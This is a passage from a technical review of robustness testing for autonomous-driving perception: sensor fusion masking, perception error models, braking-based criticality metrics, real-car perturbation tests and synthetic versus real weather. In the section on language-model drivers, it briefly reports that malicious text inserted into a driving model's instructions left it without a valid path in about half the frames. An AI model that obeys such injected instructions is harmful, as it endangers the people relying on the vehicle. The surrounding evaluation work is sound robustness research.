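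Making the earlier frame stale shifted the representation by nearly the same amount as making the latest frame stale, but only the stale latest frame had a large effect on prediction. The stale earlier frame still changed the planner's first choice among the candidates in 22 of 50 tasks. Random frame loss had a small effect partly because the planner often still had the latest frame. Each new frame had a 40% chance of being lost, and the latest frame was missing in 21 of the 50 tasks. A timing test should therefore record which frames the planner used.

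The task success results are much weaker evidence. The robot succeeded in 60% of tasks with clean images, 50% with overexposure and 52% in low light. When images were delayed by ten steps, the candidate ranked first with clean images fell to a median rank of 89.5, but success rose to 66%. Every confidence interval for the change in success included zero, so the study doesn't establish whether the degradations reduced success, increased it or had no effect.

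Fifty tasks are too few to establish whether the degradations lower the success rate. On average, each image degradation turned about six successes into failures and three failures into successes. With these counts, a 95% interval for the change in success rate extends roughly 12 percentage points either side of the estimate, more than the 10-point drop under overexposure.

Lee and Zhang also tried a reverse swap, restoring only the latest frame in a delayed history. The planner's decision moved closer to the clean one in 7 of 10 cases. If the swap made no difference, a count of 7 or more would still happen by chance 17% of the time. They did not test whether the robot then completed more tasks.

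These profiles may not carry over to another network. On a second task, moving a cube, motion blur shifted the original model's representation by 4.69 steps, but only 10% of that shift remained in the prediction. In a different model, blur shifted the representation by 0.142, and 95% of that shift remained.

### How one sensor can mask the loss of another

Fusion can damp an error so much that it barely shows in tests of the final output. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, blurred parts of the nuScenes camera images with patterns taken from real lens dirt, and separately removed 90% of lidar points at random. They did not retrain the network. The table gives mAP in percent.

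| Degraded sensor | That sensor alone: clean, degraded | Both sensors: clean, degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 35.6, 20.9 | 68.5, 65.7 |
| Lidar | 64.7, 34.1 | 68.5, 50.1 |

The dirt lowered the camera-only score by 41% but the fused score by only 4%. The camera still matters, especially when the lidar is degraded. It raises the score by 3.8 points when the lidar is clean and by 16 points when 90% of the lidar points are missing. In one scene, the network detected an object five samples late with the degraded lidar alone, or 2.5 seconds at the dataset's labelling rate, but detected it at once when the clean camera was added.

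Testing the camera only with a perfect lidar measures the camera's value when it is least needed. Fog and dirt can degrade both sensors at once, which Kumar and colleagues did not test. Their random dropout also keeps more of the distant lidar points than fog would.

A fusion network can score highly with both sensors and still fail when one is missing. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) removed each sensor completely from a trained BEVFusion network. The network's mAP fell from 66.9 to 56.4 without the camera and to 1.1 without the lidar. The camera-only score of 35.6 in the other study probably came from a version trained on camera input alone. The fused network apparently never learned to detect objects without lidar, even though the images contain enough information to find many of them.

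Essl and colleagues then trained a modified network on a mixture of inputs from both sensors, from lidar alone and from the camera alone. Its mAP was 67.4 with both sensors, 64.5 without the camera and 20.0 without the lidar, so in this case the extra robustness did not lower mAP on complete data.

An engineer can look for masking by measuring each sensor's branch before fusion, then degrading the sensors together. If a camera fault barely affects the fused output when the lidar is clean but affects it strongly when the lidar is degraded, the lidar was masking the fault. If the fault has little effect either way, the network may hardly use the camera, as SemoDepth hardly used its radar.

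### Perception error models

Running a detector on rendered images for thousands of simulated drives takes a lot of computation. A perception error model avoids this by replacing the sensors and the network with a statistical model of their mistakes. It takes the simulator's true list of objects, removes some, shifts others and passes the result to the planner. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses such a model, with missed detections and measurement noise, to analyse a car's controller mathematically.

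In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built their models by running the perception software of Baidu's Apollo on nuScenes recordings and comparing its output with the labels. They divided the car's surroundings into cells by 30° sectors and 10 m rings, with four levels of visibility in each cell. For every combination of cell and visibility, they estimated the chance that a detected object stays detected, the chance that the software finds a missed object in the next step, and a Gaussian distribution of errors in distance and direction. An object in the model can therefore stay undetected over several steps. For cells with little data, they drew on neighbouring cells.

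In simulations with a jaywalking pedestrian, the camera-only model led the car to within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, while the lidar model never did. Both models detected the pedestrian at a similar rate. The difference came from the camera model's position errors, which recall does not measure.

The central assumption is that errors in the simulation follow the same pattern as errors in the data used to fit the model. Piazzoni and colleagues leave weather to future work, so an engineer would need to fit a separate model at each fog density. Their models also produce no false detections, so they cannot cause braking for an object that isn't there.

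A model can also get the pattern of misses over time wrong. If it gives each miss a fixed chance of ending at every frame, it gets the average length right but may underestimate how often long misses occur. Suppose 90% of misses last one frame and 10% last 50 frames, for an average of 5.9 frames. A model fitted to that average would predict that 0.5% of misses last at least 30 frames, when in fact 10% do.

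Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models*, tested how much the pattern of missed detections matters. They simulated a junction whose traffic lights respond to vehicles that automated cars detect. With random misses that became more likely with distance, the average delay was 63.6 s. With MIDAR, a model that also accounts for vehicles blocking the lidar's view, the delay was 76.8 s, although the cars detected a similar number of vehicles on average. A lorry can leave a lasting gap in what a car detects, so the controller underestimates the queue and gives it too little green time.

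The junction simulation did not include the real detector, so it cannot show which delay is more accurate. A second experiment included the detector and used its detections to reconstruct vehicles' paths. Simulating misses at random underestimated the resulting position error by 10%, while MIDAR came within 0.2%. This is good evidence that matching the average miss rate is not enough to reproduce the position error.

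### GAS, a surrogate for the whole vehicle

Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *GAS*, replace perception, control and vehicle motion together with a surrogate based on polynomial chaos. Their main example is a farm robot that steers between two rows of crops by estimating its heading and its distance from the centre line from camera images. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of 121 combinations of true heading and distance. Render 350 images at each, with random crops, growth stages and lighting, and record the network's estimates.
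2. Fit polynomials that predict the mean and spread of these estimates for any heading and distance.
3. Combine this error model with the steering and motion equations, and fit one polynomial that calculates the robot's next state from its current state and a random perception error.
4. Apply the polynomial repeatedly, drawing a new random error at each step, to estimate the chance that the robot hits the crops.

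The analysis took 8.5 hours, nearly all of it spent collecting images, compared with 19.5 hours for ordinary simulation. An engineer who changes only the steering can reuse the error model and repeat the analysis in seconds. Joshi and colleagues report an average speed-up of 3.7 times over five scenarios, but two of these involve aircraft and no camera. In the three camera scenarios, the speed-up was 2.1 to 2.3 times.

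The surrogate's estimates of the chance of staying safe closely matched those from the full simulation, though individual outputs could differ. On a straight road, for example, the car ended an average of 0.16 m from the lane centre in the surrogate and 0.08 m in the full simulation.

GAS also calculates Sobol indices, on average 1.4 times faster than a baseline that already uses the error model for systems with a camera. For the farm robot, these indices divide the variance among heading, distance and the random perception error. Lighting and crop type have no separate indices because step 2 merges them into the error distribution. To measure the effect of darkness, an engineer would have to add the light level as an input to the error model.

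Step 4 draws each perception error independently of the last, but persistent degradations cause correlated errors. If the robot's distance estimates have independent errors of 0.1 m, their average over 100 steps is off by about 0.01 m. But if low sun shifts every estimate by 0.1 m in the same direction, the robot will tend to drive 0.1 m off centre, nearly half the 0.228 m offset at which it hits the crop stems. Before using the surrogate, an engineer should measure how strongly successive errors are correlated on real drives. If the correlation is high, the simulation should carry part of each error over to the next step.

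## Measuring the effect on driving behaviour

Detection scores count missed pedestrians equally, although one miss may have no effect on the drive and another may end in a collision. An engineer has to know how far away the pedestrian was, how fast the car was going and what the planner would have done to tell the two cases apart.

### Why the same error can be harmless or fatal

At 30 km/h on a slippery road, the car in the pedestrian example needs 22 m to stop. It covers 8.3 m during a reaction time of one second and 13.7 m while braking. If fog delays the first detection from 40 m to 30 m, the car still stops in time. It hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h if it first detects them at 18 m, and at about 26 km/h if it first detects them at 12 m.

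Braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 50 km/h on the same road, the car needs 52 m to stop. If the first detection comes at 25 m, which is early enough at 30 km/h, the car is still travelling at about 42 km/h on impact.

How early an object must be detected also depends on the planner. If the planner slows the vehicle to 20 km/h in dense fog, the vehicle can stop within 12 m, so detection can come much later. A planner that can change lanes may not need to stop the vehicle at all. If the planner waits for the tracker to confirm an object, however, the vehicle covers part of the available distance before it reacts.

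### Weighting errors by the effort to avoid a crash

Several recent measures try to estimate these consequences from recorded data, without running a planner. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

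a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)),

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set to 0.3 s. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h and misses it for one second. If the miss starts at 50 m, the required braking rises from 2.1 to 3.0 m/s², which is still moderate. If it starts at 25 m, the requirement rises from 4.6 to 13.9 m/s², above the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the physical limit.

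For each missed object, the maximum deceleration rate (MDR) is the hardest braking required at any point during the miss. For each phantom object, false speed reduction (FSR) is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. A third measure is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear. The table shows the totals for cars in nuScenes.

| System | Missed cars | Total MDR (m/s²) | Phantom cars | Total FSR (m/s) |
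|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 7,550 | 36,239 | 60,242 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 8,247 | 40,172 | 39,955 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 9,766 | 3,440 | 4,723 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but its phantoms would have caused less unnecessary braking. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms and the highest total for missed cars. The score cut-off may explain part of this pattern, because it was 0.1 for all three systems although their scores are calibrated differently.

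These measures assume a simple planner that treats every bounding box as correct, brakes at a constant rate and has no map. In one scene, a system missed a car in its lane for 38 frames. The MDR reached the 10 m/s² limit, but steering around the car would have required only 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Whether that miss was dangerous depends on whether the planner would have changed lanes.

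The lack of a map has a larger effect. Kaul and colleagues score an object only if it and the car could collide within five seconds, assuming both can accelerate, brake or swerve within set limits. Because this check ignores lanes, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR were outside the car's path. A stricter check, which extrapolates one path for each vehicle, reduced the number of scored misses from 12,446 to 303. The results depend too heavily on the collision check to establish how many errors were dangerous. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find errors that need closer examination, and say the measures do not replace closed-loop tests.

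The highest FSR in the study is 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, far more than a car could actually lose. It equals 20 seconds of braking at the 10 m/s² limit. The value can get this high because the recorded car never slows down for the phantom, so the calculation keeps adding more braking.

### Adding injury severity and lanes

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines object and lane detection in one safety score between 0 and 1. Each missed object is weighted by its criticality times its severity. Criticality depends mainly on the time to a collision or near miss, and falls from almost 1 at one second to almost 0 at four seconds. Severity comes from statistical models of injuries in real accidents. The worst miss counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one and the second worst 4 times as much, which keeps many harmless detections from hiding one dangerous miss.

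In one simulated scene, a car on a collision course went undetected for 28 frames. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1, a standard measure that combines missed and false detections, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The example shows how the object score works, but it is not evidence about a real detector, because Gamerdinger and colleagues generated the detections with a statistical sensor model.

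The severity scale is questionable for pedestrians. For a 40-year-old hit at 30 km/h, the injury model gives a 34% chance of serious injury. EPSM treats any chance below 50% as harmless to the pedestrian and assigns it a severity below 0.4. If the scale is linear, this pedestrian's severity is about 0.27. If the detector misses this pedestrian and there are no other critical objects, the object score is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73, which EPSM labels "good, low risk of bodywork damage".

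EPSM also assumes that the car follows the lane it detects. A missed vehicle in the next lane therefore lowers the final score further only if the lane detection is also wrong. This assumption is reasonable for a planner that stays in its lane, but not for one that swerves or overtakes.

### The NIST stop-sign tests

The stop-sign study by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST bases its pass mark on a specific manoeuvre. The average confidence of five detectors must reach 0.75 before the car comes within its stopping distance of the sign. For speed s in km/h, reaction time r in seconds and road friction f, that distance in metres is

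s·r/3.6 + s²/(250f).

At 48.29 km/h (30 miles per hour) with a one-second reaction time, the car travels 13.4 m before braking. Braking takes another 12.4 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) or 37.3 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25), for total stopping distances of 25.8 m and 50.7 m. The study uses the dry-road limit of 25.55 m in every simulated scenario, including those with rain. A detector that became confident at 30 m in a downpour would therefore pass, although the car would need about 20 m more than that to stop.

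The first set of tests, in the CARLA simulator, combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios (3⁵ × 4). A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather, more kinds of obstruction and altered signs. The detectors passed in many scenarios. Of the weather factors, fog and a low sun had the largest effects, and obstruction delayed detection further. The table lists four of the failures.

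| Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it stayed above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, parked ambulance hides part of the sign | about 0 | below 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | about 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Clear, altered sign | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Dense fog, low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

Confidence sometimes fell as the car approached. In the rainy night scenario, it dropped from 0.68 at 16.55 m to 0.55 three metres later. On a real road at 10 miles per hour, with a person partly hiding the sign, it fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m and recovered just before the 6 m stopping distance. A planner that released the brakes during such a drop might not stop in time. The tests cannot show whether this would happen, because the simulated car kept a constant speed and a person drove the real one.

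Vassilev and colleagues measure sensitivity by the standard deviation of the five detectors' scores, but this is a poor proxy for danger. The standard deviation is 0.4 whether one detector is certain of the sign and four miss it, or four are certain and one misses it. Disagreement also disappears when all five detectors fail, as they did at the stopping distance in the second real-road test, at 25 miles per hour. Vassilev and colleagues recognise low disagreement with low confidence as a sign of systemic failure.

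The choice of proxy also affected the test plan, because the standard deviation across the five detectors determined which weather factors were selected for the second set. A factor that made all five fail together could have looked unimportant. This is a realistic concern, since all five were trained on the same image collection and may share its gaps. Average confidence at the stopping distance is the more useful result, and a company testing its own car would need that figure for the detector it uses.

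### From segmentation scores to simulated driving

A research group in Munich has compared offline results with driving behaviour, first in simulators and then on a real car. In the simulator study, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested 32 perturbations, including ordinary corruptions and artificial changes such as false colours. They measured the effect on a segmentation network offline. They also had DAVE-2, a small network that turns camera images directly into steering and speed commands, drive ten roads in two simulators, with the perturbations applied at five severities.

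| Perturbation | Segmentation overlap (0.66 when clean) | Successful drives, Udacity simulator | Successful drives, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise degraded segmentation the most but hardly affected driving, while snow did the reverse in one simulator. The offline and driving tests used different networks, so the mismatch may come from the networks rather than from the difference between open-loop and closed-loop testing. Results also differed between the two simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to how each simulator models the car's motion, though each also had its own trained version of DAVE-2.

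### The 2026 tests on a real car

The follow-up, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), removed the first of these problems by testing the same systems offline and on the road. It applied 41 camera and 31 lidar perturbations to a Volkswagen Passat. In the camera tests, a DAVE-2-style network with eight main layers steered the car. In the lidar tests, a small version of Autoware found obstacles by geometric clustering alone and planned a path around them.

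They tested each perturbation at three stages:

1. Offline, they applied it to a 128-second recording and measured how far the output moved from the output on clean data. The measures were steering error for the camera network and the share of detections that remained for the lidar system.
2. On the car's computers, they checked that the perturbation ran fast enough, within 33 ms per image or 200 ms per point cloud.
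3. On a public street, they fed the perturbed data to the system as it drove at 20 km/h. They started at the highest severity and moved to a lower one after each failure.

Five camera and 11 lidar perturbations were too slow to use in the driving tests, including the camera fog and most of the physically detailed lidar weather. One snow model took an average of 36 seconds per point cloud. The tests therefore used a simplified lidar fog that deletes points based only on distance, and the car collided at all three severities. These collisions may overstate the effect of real fog, because offline the simplified fog left as few as 52% of the detections, compared with 73% and 87% for two more detailed fog models.

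In the driving tests, 15 of the 36 camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 lidar perturbations caused at least one failure. Camera failures included steering so violently that the run could not start, turning too much or too little, and hitting parked cars. Most lidar failures were collisions, and six lidar perturbations caused a failure at every severity. With false colours, the car completed 13 to 57% of the route before colliding, and with a high-pass filter it completed 96% before failing.

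The next table splits the perturbations tested on the road into halves by the size of their offline effect and shows how many in each half caused a failure.

| | Larger offline effect | Smaller offline effect |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Lidar | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Offline steering error was a useful rough filter for the camera network, but an engineer who road-tested only the half of the perturbations with the highest error would have missed two failures. For the lidar system, the share of detections that remained under perturbation hardly separated dangerous perturbations from harmless ones. In individual cases, offline and driving tests can give very different results.

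| Perturbation | Offline result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops, camera | Mean squared steering error 0.80 | Completed at the highest severity |
| JPEG compression, camera | 0.35 | Failed at the three highest of five severities |
| High-pass filter, camera | 0.10 | Collided at the highest severity |
| Random thinning, lidar | At least 65% of detections left | Completed at the highest severity |
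| Fewer beams, lidar | At least 65% left | Collided at the two highest of three severities |
| Impulse noise, lidar | At least 95% left | Failed at all three severities |

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that timing explains many of the lidar failures. In successful runs, the system detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 m on average, but some vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections and then reappeared. The planner then had to keep changing its path, and a short gap in detection at the wrong moment could cause a collision.

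The rank correlation between offline steering error and failure on the road was 0.56 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.64). For lost lidar detections it was 0.40 (0.16 to 0.61). Position error had no significant correlation with failure. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that offline metrics do not reliably identify the most harmful perturbations, partly because none of the five camera cases with the largest steering error was among the five with the highest failure rate.

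That lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it appears. These tests comprised 119 runs on the road, about one for each perturbation and severity. With a single run, the failure rate can only be 0 or 1, so dozens of cases tie for the highest rate and any choice of a top five among them is arbitrary. The outcome of a single run also depends partly on chance, which tends to lower the correlations. In a separate test on a wet road, the same camera network completed one of three runs, left the road in another and collided in the third.

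That separate test compared the original camera network with a copy trained further on perturbed images. Each network drove three times in each of four conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and real raindrops. The original failed 11 of its 12 runs, while the retrained network completed all 12. The original had completed its route with synthetic raindrops at the highest severity, yet it failed all three runs with real ones. The real-raindrop runs used a longer route, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that passing a test with synthetic rain does not guarantee passing one with real rain.

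All the driving took place on one 450 m street with parked cars, no lane markings and no junctions, and the camera network was trained to drive on that same street. The network is far smaller than those in most current research, and it has no separate planner to correct a bad output. The lidar system contains no deep detection network. The study is therefore good evidence that offline and road results can differ, but the size of the difference may not be the same in a modern pipeline.

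### End-to-end and language-model drivers

Larger end-to-end networks also plan a path directly from sensor data. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on nuScenes recordings with six sensor corruptions at three severities. Some were built on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write the planned path as text. The tests were open-loop, so a "collision" means a planned path crossed a recorded object.

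Motion blur less than doubled the average path error of UniAD, an end-to-end network without a language model, from 0.66 to 1.18 m, but raised its collision rate ninefold, from 0.13% to 1.18%. A small sideways error adds little to the average path error but can put the car in another vehicle's way.

OpenEMMA, a driving system built on a language model, had a collision rate of 0.58% on clean data and between 0.53% and 0.58% under every sensor corruption. Besides the camera image, it receives five seconds of the car's past speed and curvature, which the corruptions do not affect. Its output may therefore hardly depend on the image, just as a fusion network's output can be unaffected by its radar input. Replacing the image with a blank one would test this.

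Missing outputs can also make a driving model look safer than it is. When Liao and colleagues inserted malicious text into the instructions of their own model, it gave no valid path in 2,916 of 5,689 frames. Its collision rate fell from 0.14% to 0.10% because the calculation left those frames out. Their corrected score multiplies the relative collision rate by one plus the share of invalid outputs, but this only raises it to 101% of the clean value, so a model that planned no path in half the frames would still seem almost unaffected. An engineer should report invalid outputs separately and test how the car responds to them.

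Closed-loop benchmarks let such errors build up. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a network on long routes in CARLA with the camera, the lidar or both degraded. The network estimates how reliable each part of the sensor data is and gives damaged parts less weight, so it can still use the rest of the image when mud covers one corner of the lens. It drove better than the comparison networks in all three conditions. It had trained on the same family of simulated faults, though with different routes and severities, so its advantage could be smaller under unfamiliar faults.

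Tao and colleagues report route completion and traffic infractions as well as an overall driving score. Both route completion and infractions are necessary, because a car that stops whenever the image blurs slightly commits few infractions but does not complete its route.

### When open-loop results are enough

Open-loop tests are enough to reject a detector that fails a fixed requirement. If a car has no other way to find pedestrians and its detector misses too many within 22 m in fog in which the car is allowed to drive, no planner can react to the missed pedestrians. Open-loop tests also work for comparing detectors on the same scenes, locating a sharp drop on a response curve and choosing conditions for driving tests. They can support a claim that a detector passes if the requirement allows for the planner's worst case, including late confirmation and several misses in a row.

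Closed-loop tests are necessary when the car's response changes the next input. This is always true of a network that steers directly, since a small steering error shifts the camera's view and may lead to a larger error in the next frame. It is also true when a planner reacts to flickering or misplaced boxes, slows down because of poor visibility, or brakes for a nonexistent object while traffic is following the car. A perception error model can reduce the computation these tests need if it reproduces how long missed detections last.

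Real-car tests cannot cover every condition. Showing a success rate above 95% for one perturbation at one severity takes 59 trials without a failure, about half the number of perturbation runs in the Munich study (119). Most closed-loop runs will therefore take place in simulation, where the result also depends on how realistic the synthetic fog or rain is.

To test the pedestrian claim, an engineer could first sweep visibility on recorded data to find where recall within 22 m starts to fall. Closed-loop runs can then focus on visibilities near that point, with pedestrians stepping out at different distances. Each run should record the impact speed or, if there is no collision, the smallest gap to the pedestrian, and any braking when the road was clear.

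## Checking synthetic degradations against real conditions

Most of the tests described so far add fog, rain or blur to clear recordings. Their results apply to real weather only if the network responds similarly to the artificial and real versions. Researchers usually assume this without checking it.

### Appearance, signal and response

A synthetic degradation can look real to people, have the same measurable properties as the real one (such as contrast, noise or number of lidar points), or change the network's output by the same amount as the real one. A sensitivity result depends on the network's response, which may differ from its response to the real degradation even when the appearance and measurable properties match.

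*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* tested whether fog that looks more realistic is also more useful for training detectors. In 440 side-by-side comparisons at the same visibility, 22 participants chose the study's new fog as more realistic than an older method's fog 93% of the time. Detectors were then pretrained on each kind of fog, trained further on real foggy images and tested on other real ones. Mean mAP was 0.272 with the new fog and 0.279 with the old, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Both methods used the same depth estimates in the detector experiment, so its images were not exactly those the participants had judged. The experiment also measured the fog's value as training data, which is related to, but different from, how a trained network responds to fog.

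Signal checks can also mislead. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulator that generates camera and lidar data from text prompts. When its developers changed only the weather sentence for one highway scene from sunny to foggy, the share of laser pulses with a valid return fell from 0.587 to 0.478, with most of the loss beyond 50 m. Fog should produce this pattern, but the prompt does not specify visibility in metres, so nobody can compare the result with a particular real fog. The mean intensity of the returns rose, although fog weakens every echo. This could be correct, because losing the faintest distant echoes raises the average, or it could be a simulator error, and the average alone is not enough to tell which. The slanted-edge test of the windscreen model was also a signal check, so it did not show how a network responds to real glass.

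### Do synthetic tests rank networks correctly?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on response in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images recorded in ordinary weather. They scored each network on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and again on ACDC, a set of real images taken in bad conditions. According to *ICM* (2026), ACDC has 4,006 images, divided evenly among night, fog, rain and snow.

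The table gives the correlation between the two mIoU scores across networks. The third column is the squared correlation, which is the share of the variance in real scores that a linear fit to the synthetic scores explains. The last column is the probability that the synthetic test ranks two randomly chosen networks correctly, assuming the scores are jointly normal.

| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation | Variance explained | Chance of right order |
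|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude at one point that researchers no longer need to collect real images of such conditions. Elsewhere they limit the claim to "relative analysis", and their data support only this narrower version. Suppose three networks have an mIoU of 60, 55 and 50 in synthetic fog and 40, 35 and 30 in real fog. The correlation is 1, but the synthetic test overestimates every score by 20 points. An engineer could use the synthetic test to choose the best network, but not to find out whether that network is good enough.

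Even the ranking may reflect robustness less than it seems to. The study correlates scores rather than drops in score, and a network that is better in clear weather will tend to score higher on both tests. Correlating each network's drops from its clean score would show how much of the 0.759 correlation remains. ACDC also comes from different drives, so the real scores reflect new places and a different camera as well.

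The fog result is particularly uncertain. The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and backbone (the part that extracts image features) for Cityscapes. If these were independent, the 95% intervals would be −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Many are closely related, such as six sizes of one design, so the true intervals are probably wider.

Appearance was again a poor guide to how well a synthetic corruption predicted performance in real conditions. Synthetic snow looks unlike real snow but had the highest correlation, and synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The fog corruption adds random haze without accounting for distance, which may explain its weak result. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, so its low correlation with night is weak evidence about methods that darken them properly. The study also used only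 one severity, so it doesn't show whether thicker or thinner synthetic fog would have matched better.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) repeats the claim that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real ones. It comes from the same group and uses the same two datasets for the comparison, so it isn't independent confirmation. It tests object detectors only on synthetic corruptions, so it doesn't show whether the claim holds for detectors.

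An older paper, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020), was less encouraging. It found that robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural differences between sets of real photographs. Training on more diverse data was the only thing that helped with several of these natural shifts. The two findings are compatible, because a fog or snow corruption is at least meant to imitate the condition in the real test, whereas few corruptions imitate a change in how people collect photographs.

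### Real and simulated weather on three kinds of sensor

In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to detectors. They drove about 700 km around Beijing with a camera, an 80-beam lidar and two radars, and labelled 10,117 frames, including simulated ones. They trained detectors on clear recordings, then tested them on recordings of actual bad weather and on clear recordings degraded with published tools.

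The table shows AP for cars. Some scores are identical across unrelated conditions. For example, the camera detector scored 38.78 in all six conditions simulated with Robo3D, which was designed for lidar. These repeated scores probably come from data that the tool left unchanged, so the table lists them as likely clean scores and omits them from the simulated results.

| Sensor and weather | Real | Simulated | Likely clean score |
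|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, light snow | 54.1 | 15.1 and 25.6 | 33.2 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6 and 22.7 | 33.2 |
| Lidar, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 | 33.2 |
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 | 38.8 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 to 22.4 | 38.8 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Arbe radar, fog | 9.0 | 28.6 | 28.9 |

The real and simulated tests used different scenes, so their scores are only weak evidence that the simulations are too harsh for lidar and, in fog and moderate snow, too mild for cameras. Fog should harm lidar and barely affect radar, yet compared with their likely clean scores, the lidar detector scored higher in real fog and the radar detector scored much lower. Differences in traffic and distance, or a small number of cars, probably affected these scores more than the fog did.

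Wang and colleagues count a simulation as good when its score is within 30% of the real one. If the simulated and real scenes are not matched, the scores may agree by coincidence or differ for reasons unrelated to the simulation's quality.

### When heavier snow improves the score

Real snow can also change the objects themselves. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, tested five lidar detectors on two winter datasets, WADS-3D from Michigan and CADC from Ontario. They sorted frames by the number of points that a filter attributed to snowflakes. In both datasets, AP for cars rose as that number increased, whereas simulations of falling snow predict that detection gets steadily worse with heavier snowfall.

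The flakes themselves did some harm on WADS-3D, where filtering them out improved AP by an average of 6.7%, but filtering made almost no difference on CADC. The upward trend remained after filtering because cars in the snowier frames had more lidar points on them. Yang and Bos suggest that a layer of snow makes a car larger and scatters light back to the sensor from angles at which smooth paint would reflect it away. Flakes close to the car may also count as part of it. Most snow simulations leave out settled snow on objects, so they cannot reproduce either effect of the layer.

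This is good evidence that sorting scores by weather alone can mislead, but weak evidence that snow helps detection in general. Neither dataset includes clear weather, and the snowiest frames may come from easier streets. The analysis also covers only cars, and pedestrians don't stand still long enough to collect the same layer of snow. Pooling datasets can mislead too. Yang and Bos cite an analysis that found losses of up to 50% in heavy snow, but it combined recordings from different lidars.

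Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025), in *How Hard is Snow?*, built a better reference set by pairing CADC's 74 snowy sequences with clear ones. They searched more than 400 clear sequences recorded by the same car during the same period, and preferred the same road, direction and lane. Because 21 snowy sequences had no close match, they paired 15 of these by hand with clear sequences from similar places elsewhere. The two halves had similar traffic, with about 90,000 labelled cars in snow and 82,000 in clear weather.

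Such pairs would allow a direct test of a snow simulator. An engineer could add synthetic snow to the clear half and compare the detector's losses there with its losses on the snowy half. Tang and colleagues did not try this, because existing simulators did not fit their lidar without careful tuning.

### Training data that already contain the test

Training on a test's own synthetic effects can flatten the response curve without improving performance in real weather.

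*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* found that training on synthetic fog improved detection in synthetic fog but not in real fog. The study compared one detector trained on 270,000 clear images with two trained on foggy versions of the same images. In synthetic fog, the clear-trained detector lost accuracy noticeably, while the fog-trained detectors both reached an mAP of about 0.32. In real fog, the clear-trained detector scored 0.065 and the other two scored 0.063 and 0.059.

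All three real-fog scores are very low. A detector trained on real foggy images from the same source as the test reached 0.255, so the change of dataset probably caused most of the drop and could have hidden a small benefit of fog training. Even so, the score in familiar synthetic fog cannot be used to estimate the score in real fog.

To check whether a detector was trained on the same synthetic degradation used to test it, an engineer can first list every artificial change used in training, including the pretraining of any downloaded backbone. If the records are incomplete, the engineer can also test the detector with a second, independently written fog model set to the same visibility. Suppose the detector finds 96% of pedestrians in the first fog and 85% in the second, while a detector that never trained on fog finds 84% in both. The first detector has probably adapted to the specific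 way the first model renders fog.

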